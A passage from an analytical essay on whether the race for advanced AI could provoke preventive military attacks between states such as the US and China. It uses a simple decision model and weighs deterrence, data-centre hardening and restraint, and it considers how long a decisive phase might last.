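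Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. One possible reason, based on their variables, is that a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do and might have better weapons, so it could lose less in an attack and be more likely to succeed. A follower would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. If this is right, the greater danger comes from a leader trying to make its lead permanent.

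Some Americans already want their government to consider attacking first. A CNAS study by Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise for US officials to explore how and when they could keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology in case China gets there first. Stokes would have officials consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China has AGI. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely called the proposal reckless. Stokes is asking for an exercise rather than an attack, but Chinese planners who read about it could reasonably conclude that their data centres need protection.

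In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Delaney thinks China would find it easier to attack American AI infrastructure if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A war that began for other reasons could therefore remove one of the main obstacles to sabotage.

### How a false belief could cause a war

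A follower may attack because it fears being dominated, even if that fear is mistaken. Let p be the follower's estimate of the chance that it will be dominated if it does nothing, L the loss that domination would bring, e the chance that an attack would prevent it, and c the loss it expects from attacking, including the risk of a wider war. Attacking looks better than waiting if peL is greater than c, or p is greater than c/(eL).

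Suppose the follower would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 by attacking, and an attack works 80% of the time. The follower then attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 25%. A government that believed the chance was 30% would start a war even if the true chance was zero. It might never discover the mistake, because after a successful attack nobody could know what the project would have achieved. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that didn't exist, and a future AI capability would be even harder to check.

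The same calculation shows how counteraction can prevent dominance. If the danger is real, a follower that attacks when it is only 25% sure might save itself, but it may be too late if it waits for near certainty. A government that demands stronger evidence is less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to miss a real threat.

Time pressure makes mistakes more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought there was. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they let other officials question the evidence.

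### Restraint and resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making attacks less useful rather than threatening more of them. They draw on the Cold War idea that a nuclear force able to ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. They want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes, not to win the race or slow it down.

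Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about AI in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Above all, it would protect its infrastructure and prepare its population for attacks and accidents. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also puts resilience at the centre of a competitive national strategy for AI.

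Dispersing and hardening the leader's data centres would weaken a follower's case for a preventive attack. If this reduced the attack's chance of success from 80% to 40%, the follower would need to put the chance of domination above 50%, rather than 25%, before attacking. A government with mild or poorly founded fears would no longer have a reason to start a war.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their data centres. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The disagreement is partly about what is being protected. Dominance becomes harder to achieve if the follower protects its power grid, army and nuclear command. But if the leader hardens its data centres, the follower loses a way to stop the leader and might attack before the hardening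 is finished.

Whether the leader should harden its data centres depends on whether dominance is possible. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. In that case, hardening makes a pointless war less likely without giving the leader decisive power. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would give the leader such power, hardening might protect the project that ends the balance of power.

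Restraint has limits too. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Delaney points out that the United States would find it hard to bind itself before gaining a decisive advantage, because nobody could make it keep its word afterwards. Inspections could show whether a leader was building the means to dominate, but they would help only if they did so while the follower could still respond.

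### Days, months or years

How much rivals can do depends on the length of the decisive phase, which runs from the first clear sign that the leader is pulling away to when the leader can use its advantage. Rivals can't use all of this time, because they have to notice the sign and decide what to do. The table assumes that noticing and deciding take three months.

| Length of the decisive phase | Time left to act | What the follower can do |
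|---|---|---|
| 10 days | None | Only what it has prepared and authorised in advance |
| 7 months | 4 months | Use malware already in place, launch missiles, steal a model, disperse its forces |
| 3 years | 2 years and 9 months | All of these, and also break into new networks, organise allies and build comparable AI |

A phase lasting only days gives the leader its best chance of surprise. But the leader would have to defeat its rival's existing nuclear forces with software and the weapons it already had, since ten days is too short to build new ones. A phase this short is also the most dangerous for a follower that expects it. The follower couldn't wait for clear evidence, so it might attack in response to a large new data centre or let automated systems decide when to retaliate. Rehman and colleagues warned of such a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

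If the phase lasts months, the follower probably has time to attack but may not have time to catch up, since Chinese developers now need four to eight months to match the best American models. Sabotage that delayed the leader by six months could give the follower enough time to catch up. War and dominance are both possible, and the result would depend on what each side had prepared.

Over several years, surprise matters much less. Rivals can copy the leader's methods, form alliances and build new weapons, and they have less reason to attack because they can hope to recover. The main exception is slow economic divergence, where a follower might tolerate a small loss each year until the leader is too rich and too well defended to stop.

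The two sides may also disagree about how long the phase will last. An American company might build a data centre to serve its customers, expecting AI to change the world over decades. If Chinese leaders believed the data centre could produce superintelligence within days of being switched on, they might attack it before it opened.
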